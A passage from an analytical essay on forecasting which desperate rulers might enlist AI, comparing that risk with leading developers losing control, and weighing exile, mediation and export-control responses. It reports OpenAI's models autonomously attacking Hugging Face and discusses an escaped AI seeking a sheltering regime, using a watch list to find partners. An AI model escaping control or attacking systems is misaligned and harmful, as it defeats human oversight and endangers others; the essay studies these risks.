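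Access to capable AI is the input most likely to change soon. If half of these leaders had it, the unfiltered figure would rise from one in 700 to one in 143, and the clean list would be five times as long. If all of them had it, analysts could no longer use access to tell the leaders apart and would have to go back to judging their fates.

### Reckless leaders who are not desperate

A watch list of desperate rulers might focus attention on the wrong people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state hurrying to gain superiority could lose control of its own AI and endanger every other state. In the study of AI-enabled coups, most of the likely plotters also had secure positions. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out,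 as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78*. OpenAI was a leading developer testing its products, and nobody there faced the threat of exile that can make a ruler desperate.

If, as in the model, a leader meets the first three conditions once in 28 years, and if a quarter of such leaders accept an AI's help and the AI betrays half of those, the chance of a betrayal is about 0.4% a year. If five leading developers each had a 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 5%, more than ten times as high. With access at 50%, the chance of a betrayal would rise to about 2%, nearly half the developers' figure. These figures are guesses and leave out leaders already at war. Still, if they are roughly right, more effort should go to the leading developers than to failing regimes, at least until access spreads.

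The comparison changes if one harm is harder to contain than the other. A leading company whose system escapes has engineers who want to regain control of it, and it can ask its government for help. A ruler who has enlisted an AI against his enemies may protect it from anyone who tries to shut it down, because he needs it. In Carl Shulman's scenario, an escaped AI looks for such a partner, so the two dangers may be stages of one event, in which a leading developer loses control of an AI and a desperate regime shelters it.

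The two groups also need different treatment. A confident leader deploys a risky system because he thinks the risk is small, so offering him exile would make no sense. Evidence that the system is unreliable might change his mind, but it would do little to deter a ruler who already accepts a 90% chance of betrayal.

### Warnings that do harm

Publishing a list like this could provoke the crackdowns that Corrado Scognamillo worries about, and it could also hasten a collapse. In the simplified model of surrender, a soldier fights as long as he thinks the chance that his comrades will fight is above 30%. If a credible public forecast lowered his estimate from 40% to 25%, he and others like him would leave, and the forecast would have helped cause the collapse it predicted.

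Foreign governments would also read a published ranking of brittle regimes. It would quantify the kind of belief that, according to RUSI's commentary, lay behind the attack on Iran, and the ruler of the top-ranked regime would have to assume that his enemies had seen it.

The list might be most useful to an escaped AI looking for partners. It would identify the rulers with the fewest alternatives and the weakest reasons to refuse, which Shulman's AI would otherwise have to research itself.

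Keeping the list secret avoids most of this but makes the forecasts impossible to check, as with the IMF model's unpublished false alarms. Forecasters could deposit each year's list with a third party and open it after two or three years. Outsiders could then count the misses, and most of the names would be too out of date to do harm. The names of rulers still in danger would need to stay secret longer.

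### Warnings that nobody acts on

Governments may ignore even a good warning. George and Holl examined the gap between warning and response in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), and the gap remains. Monnier, Benett and colleagues write in *Warning Without Response* that officials ask for more data and certainty before they act, that current emergencies take their attention, and that nobody has settled what should trigger a response or whose job it is. Some places also lack the people and money to respond quickly.

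More accurate forecasts would not solve this alone. The United States correctly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, warned of it publicly and sent the CIA director to Moscow. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that the policy response still failed to match the warning. If a warning that clear fell short, one that is right one time in 14 is unlikely to persuade a minister who is handling other crises. The minister's doubt would be reasonable, since 13 of the 14 rulers would never have been in the predicted position.

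Monnier and colleagues want agencies to agree in advance on the thresholds at which early warnings should lead to action. They also make an economic argument, citing an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar spent on preventing conflict returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had one. That estimate is for conflict in general and can't be applied to AI enlistment, because nobody has a case of it to measure, but it does suggest that cheap prevention can pay even when most of the warnings are false.

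Governments have no agreed threshold for AI emergencies. Somani and colleagues found no threshold in AI companies' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A watch list would need two thresholds, one for approaching a frightened ruler and a much higher one for acting against his AI.

### What a warning could trigger

Outsiders can change a leader's calculation by offering him a way out, helping to settle his war or making the AI less useful to him. The weak leader from the earlier example has a 5% chance of survival alone and a 50% chance with a loyal AI. The table uses invented effects for each response to show how much risk of betrayal by the AI he would then accept.

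| Response | Highest betrayal risk he accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Mediation raises his chance of survival alone to 20% | 60% |
| Limits on access cut his chance with the AI to 10% | 50% |
| A standing offer of exile, which he values at 0.4 | 39% |
| The same offer, which ends if he fights on | 20% |

Access limits and exile also work together, since even a loyal AI that could give him only a 10% chance would be worth less to him than leaving.

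Privately offering a dictator exile with a host government he trusts is the quickest response and takes the fewest resources, but it may conflict with a court's efforts to prosecute him. Governments would have to decide whether reducing the chance of a disaster that might never have happened is worth letting a guilty man escape punishment, and their decision would affect what the next dictator expects.

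Mediation takes longer, and its effects may not last. Iran's truce of April 2026 held for three months. Even a pause that short has some value, because a ruler who isn't about to lose has less reason to gamble on AI. Outsiders can also use the time to find out what AI he has, though he can use it to install an AI system.

Limits on access take the longest to work, and mistakes in applying them do the most harm. The American chip rule covers more than 20 countries under arms embargoes, including Iran, North Korea, Libya and Sudan, and requires new licences for sales to five others where officials see a high risk of diversion, according to CyberScoop. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. The embargo list depends on a country's relations with Washington, so it will not change when a particular ruler's position worsens. A ruler who expects the limits also has a reason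 to buy early.

Controls on the models themselves can be much blunter. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how, in June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its strongest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Such a step is hard to justify when the warning is probably false, and it would not affect a model that a regime had already downloaded.

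Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are one, because a regime can't copy them as it copies model weights, and large data centres are another. Company bans seem to be a weak chokepoint. After Anthropic cut off a reseller that was giving researchers in blocked countries access to Claude, the operator was back within days. In Mali, the ban came after the consultant had done enough work for the platform to run without him.

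The lead times in the cases therefore matter for choosing a response. Chips take months to buy and install, so outsiders have to start denying them to a ruler while he still looks fairly safe, when a forecast about him is most likely to be wrong. Once he has a capable model running in his own building and is losing provinces, outsiders have only days to act, and may have time only to offer him exile.
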